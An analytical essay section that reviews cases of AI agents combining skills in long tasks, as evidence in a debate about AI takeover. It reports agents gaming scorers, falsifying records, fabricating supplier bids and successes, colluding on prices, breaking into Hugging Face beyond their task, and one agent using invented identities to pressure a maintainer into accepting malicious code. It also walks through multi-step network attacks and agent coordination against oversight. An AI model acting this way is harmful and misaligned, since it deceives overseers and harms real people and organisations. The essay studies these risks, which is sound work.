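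Barak and Edelman describe a future in which companies use AI for engineering, research and advice, where it has the greatest advantage, while human executives set strategy and decide how to combine these skills. Models could then practise hacking and programming for years while getting little practice at deciding what to use them for. This depends on Barak and Edelman's claim that an AI chief executive would offer companies little. If companies found that one made more money than a human with AI advisers, they would have a strong reason to train models in strategy too.

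## Long tasks in which AI agents had to combine skills

The models that played Civilization and ran simulated software companies had to plan, but only inside a game. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents ran real shops, carried out research and attacked real companies, sometimes without anybody telling them to. The cases differ in how many subskills the agents combined and how much of the plan came from people. When an agent carries out somebody else's plan, it shows that it can do the steps, but not that it could have chosen them. It also matters whether the developer had trained the agent in that combination, though developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to tell.

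### A network attack with 32 steps

AISI's 32-step cyber range, The Last Ones, requires extensive use of only one of the five skills. A model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to explore it, break into one machine after another and take control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI found that GPT-5.5 finished in 3.

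If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to finish 3 times in 10, and at about 98.4% to finish 6 times in 10. A small improvement at each step could therefore explain why the newer version finished twice as often. These assumptions fit the number of steps completed less well, because under them Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average, but they got through about 18. The model seems to have been reliable early on and to have got stuck later, either because the later steps were harder or because it reached AISI's per-attempt limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). It was still making progress at that limit.

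Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks when it attempted them one at a time. Those tasks weren't the steps of this attack, so the difference between 73% and 30% isn't a composition gap.

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, imitated a network that controls industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished the range. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result didn't show how well it could attack the industrial ones. An early failure in a long task can hide how good or bad an agent is at the later steps. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

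AISI set the goal and gave the models their starting access, but the models had to find their own way through both networks. As at Zero Energy, they met no human defenders and were not penalised for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warns that adding defenders makes such tests much more expensive. RAND also saw one model save time and money by using progress a different model had left behind. Two systems can apparently combine their work this way without a shared plan, provided that nobody removes what the first one left.

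### Running a shop

A shopkeeper has to find suppliers, set prices, deal with customers and keep accounts. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents in real businesses, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told the model to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, but it lost money (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for much less than it had paid, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

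The shop did much better later that year, after Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Anthropic also gave it a web browser, software for tracking customers and orders, and a way to always see what each item had cost. After these changes, few weeks ended in a loss. One of the most useful changes was requiring the model to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. So some of the improvement came from people who had watched the first shop fail and written down what to do differently. Anthropic hadn't trained any of the models to run a shop.

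Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager named Seymour Cash, which was another copy of Claude. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until the morning. Anthropic thinks the manager had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both were the same model. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, probably because its job was clearly separate.

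Customers deliberately caused most of the remaining failures. The shopkeeper and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire the employee as a guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

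Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful was partly to blame, because it led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If that's right, practice at one kind of work made the models worse at another, and testing the two separately might not have revealed the problem.

The AI-run shop did worse with outsiders than with Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run their own tests, and according to Futurism, an agent with $1,000 to spend bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before going broke.

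In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. The shop had a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and the firm gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, designed the logo, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two of them. It then failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, but got one of the employees to come in at the last minute. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), people at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits.

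By late April, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. Axel Backlund, one of the firm's founders, said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) that Luna could do each task individually, but that making a profit might need "a strategic element". Sceptics of takeover would predict something close to this. The shop had only just opened, though, and a skilled human might also struggle to pay that rent by selling candles and granola. Five months later the shop was still doing badly, judging by the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which mentions a lack of customers and fast-growing losses.

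Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a positive account of its first two weeks. The contrast with San Francisco may have little to do with how well either agent combined its skills, because curiosity can bring customers to a café for two weeks and people buy coffee more often than candles.

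### Shopkeeping in simulation

Andon Labs also built a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, far more than the models on its leaderboard made.

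In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182. That isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because the rivals were competing for the same customers. The human figure is also an estimate rather than a measured result.

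The models readily combined bargaining with deception. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three keep to a minimum price, but was soon selling below it. Claude Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers, broke its agreements with the other agents and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Such tactics may be more profitable in a simulation than in real trade, where suppliers talk to one another and a bad reputation can hurt the business.

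Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes it as a step forward in alignment and a step back in performance compared with its predecessors. It still fixed prices, though less often. The score therefore depends on what a model is willing to do as well as what it can do, so a low score from a fairly honest model is weak evidence that it couldn't have combined the skills in less honest ways.

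### Research with unpublished questions

Researchers have to write software, decide what is worth testing and work out what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two AI papers that hadn't yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as Opus 4.8 when the researchers tried it on one of the papers.

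Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question in a different way. Even so, people had already chosen the questions for the agents, an advantage they wouldn't have in a takeover. The result also fits Anthropic's finding that Claude did less well at deciding what to try than at making a given program faster.

OpenAI's own agents needed help with shorter tasks. The company reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. An intervention could mean approving a purchase or rescuing a project that was going in the wrong direction. The figure weakens the defenders' case much more if most interventions were rescues, because people would then have been supplying the ability to notice mistakes, which long chains of steps depend on heavily. The figure also excludes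 tasks that failed, whether or not people helped.

### An espionage campaign that people planned

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work.

The percentage measures labour, however, and people supplied most of the plan. They chose the targets and built the system that divided each attack into stages. They also made four to six important decisions per attack, such as whether to go from exploring a network to breaking into it, and which data to take. Claude worked out the details within each stage much faster than a human team could have. It also sometimes reported successes it hadn't had, including passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

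The campaign is good evidence that a model in 2025 could do most of the steps in a long hacking operation. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model could have organised the operation, because the human operators kept control of the decisions that linked the stages. Anthropic was also reporting on the misuse of its own product, and outsiders couldn't check its estimate of how much Claude had done.

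### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any human planning it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tests. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some tests were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for a way to cheat discovered one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages over the next five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

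Most of the agents were trying to find a general way to make the automatic scorer pass a test they couldn't solve. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name, became a kind of manager. It worked on several approaches at once and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, which they often divided up and passed on. During its active periods, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that began with this one. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, using words such as HOLD and VETO, though they still had conflicts and got in one another's way.

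Some agents persuaded others to make sacrifices. The manager appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little of their allowance left and pressed them to run experiments that might ruin their own chance of passing. Several agreed, and the group learned things that no agent could have learned alone.

This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face, because they hoped the company's private data would show how the scorer operated. They had gained control of some of its servers less than three days after the first message. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and unrelated to their assigned tasks, but thought it would help their peers.

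Karnofsky assumes in his argument that AIs could coordinate against humans, and this incident makes that assumption more believable. Hundreds of agents organised themselves within days without being told to. Coordination was easier for them in one respect than it would be for the AIs Karnofsky describes, since they all had similar tests to pass and much the same reason to cooperate. METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

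The planning was much less impressive. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tests. They didn't submit it, because they had read a paper about the tests and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had got its answer. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this check, and broke into another company in the process. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI hadn't included the check. One agent might have discovered this by submitting the answer, but its run would then have ended, so the others might never have learned the score.

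This resembles the failure that sceptics expect at a backflip step, since the agents had only read about the scorer and needed to try it. The mistake didn't stop the attack, which led to a real intrusion at Hugging Face, so a group of agents with a bad plan can still do a lot of harm.

It isn't clear how new the combination was to these agents. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cooperating on those boards had raised any agent's score, the agents in July would have been doing something that training had already rewarded. This is a guess, since METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose, but if it's right, a developer can accidentally train a model to coordinate on a large scale.

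The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period METR investigated ended. Many of their runs had stopped early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR identified, and METR doesn't know why. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. The group had evidently not arranged to carry on without these coordinators. But OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its systems after 13 July.

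METR's evidence also has an unusual weakness, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, mostly as small trials of a way to deceive the scorer. The investigators saw no large-scale falsification but couldn't rule it out, and they had to rely on other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". That seems right about the agents' willingness and their ability to organise, but less so about their judgement.

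### Pressure on a software maintainer

Later the same month, an agent combined software work with an attempt to manipulate people. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions, though, were part of one long effort by one agent.

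That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project because it thought this would help it solve the range. It wrote the code, looked up the project's maintainers, and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also sent files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them.

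The agent had made its own plan to reach the goal AISI set. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the range within the rules, but agents also went outside the test in runs where their instructions were adequate.

The plan could succeed only if the code worked, its purpose stayed hidden, and a stranger trusted the sender. It failed on the last two conditions. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and refused it, despite pressure from the invented reviewers. A member of the public who received a file was also suspicious and opened it only on an isolated system.

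The maintainer was harder to persuade than the volunteers in the persuasion experiments. A maintainer who accepts bad code can harm everyone who uses the software, and checking strangers' contributions is a routine part of the job. But this was only one refusal, and AISI thought the margin between failure and success in several of the incidents had been narrow and had depended on people being watchful.

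Another agent left public messages offering to work with any others attempting the same range, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used these. Nobody had connected the agents, which makes this a small version of what happened at OpenAI.

The agent acted over about four days, from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security staff stopped every run within an hour of noticing unusual traffic. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test. If it thought they were part of the test, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do to people it knew were real, but equally strong evidence of its abilities.

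### How far the cases resemble a takeover

All of these tasks were much shorter than a takeover would be. The two incidents in July lasted days. The shops ran for months, but people were on hand to restock the shelves and rescue the agents from their mistakes. No case required an agent to keep a secret organisation going while its members had doubts and its enemies investigated. The attackers of Hugging Face lost momentum as soon as their coordinators disappeared.

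People also did nearly everything physical. They signed Luna's lease and delivered the goods that Anthropic's shopkeeper ordered. Luna hired its own staff, which supports the idea that an AI can get physical work done by employing people. But Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their wages, so an AI without a company behind it would have to give workers some other reason to trust it.

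The agents met little resistance in most of the cases, and did worse where they met more. The simulated networks had no active defences, and a model took over both of them. Customers who tried to cheat the shopkeeper usually succeeded, one maintainer defeated the invented reviewers, and Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access. None of these opponents expected an attempt to seize control of society, or had the resources a government would use to stop one. The agents weren't attempting a takeover either, and some of them might have been more careful if more had depended on staying hidden.

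Evidence from these failures goes out of date quickly. The *Wall Street Journal* held its test in 2025, and Luna ran on a model that was well behind the best by the summer of 2026. The agents in the July incidents used stronger models and got much further without human help. But stronger models don't account for all of the difference, because developers can also train agents to attack computers more easily than they can train other subskills, including running a shop.

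Published cases are also a biased sample. Agents that attack a company or buy a live fish make news, but agents that spend six hours on routine emails, spreadsheets and purchases don't, whether or not they succeed. Of AISI's 122 runs, 112 contained none of the reported actions, and most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never appeared on the message board. The bias can also run the other way, because reports would miss an agent that combined its skills well enough to avoid notice. AISI found its incident only because one agent's traffic looked odd, and it is now searching its older tests for similar incidents it may have missed.
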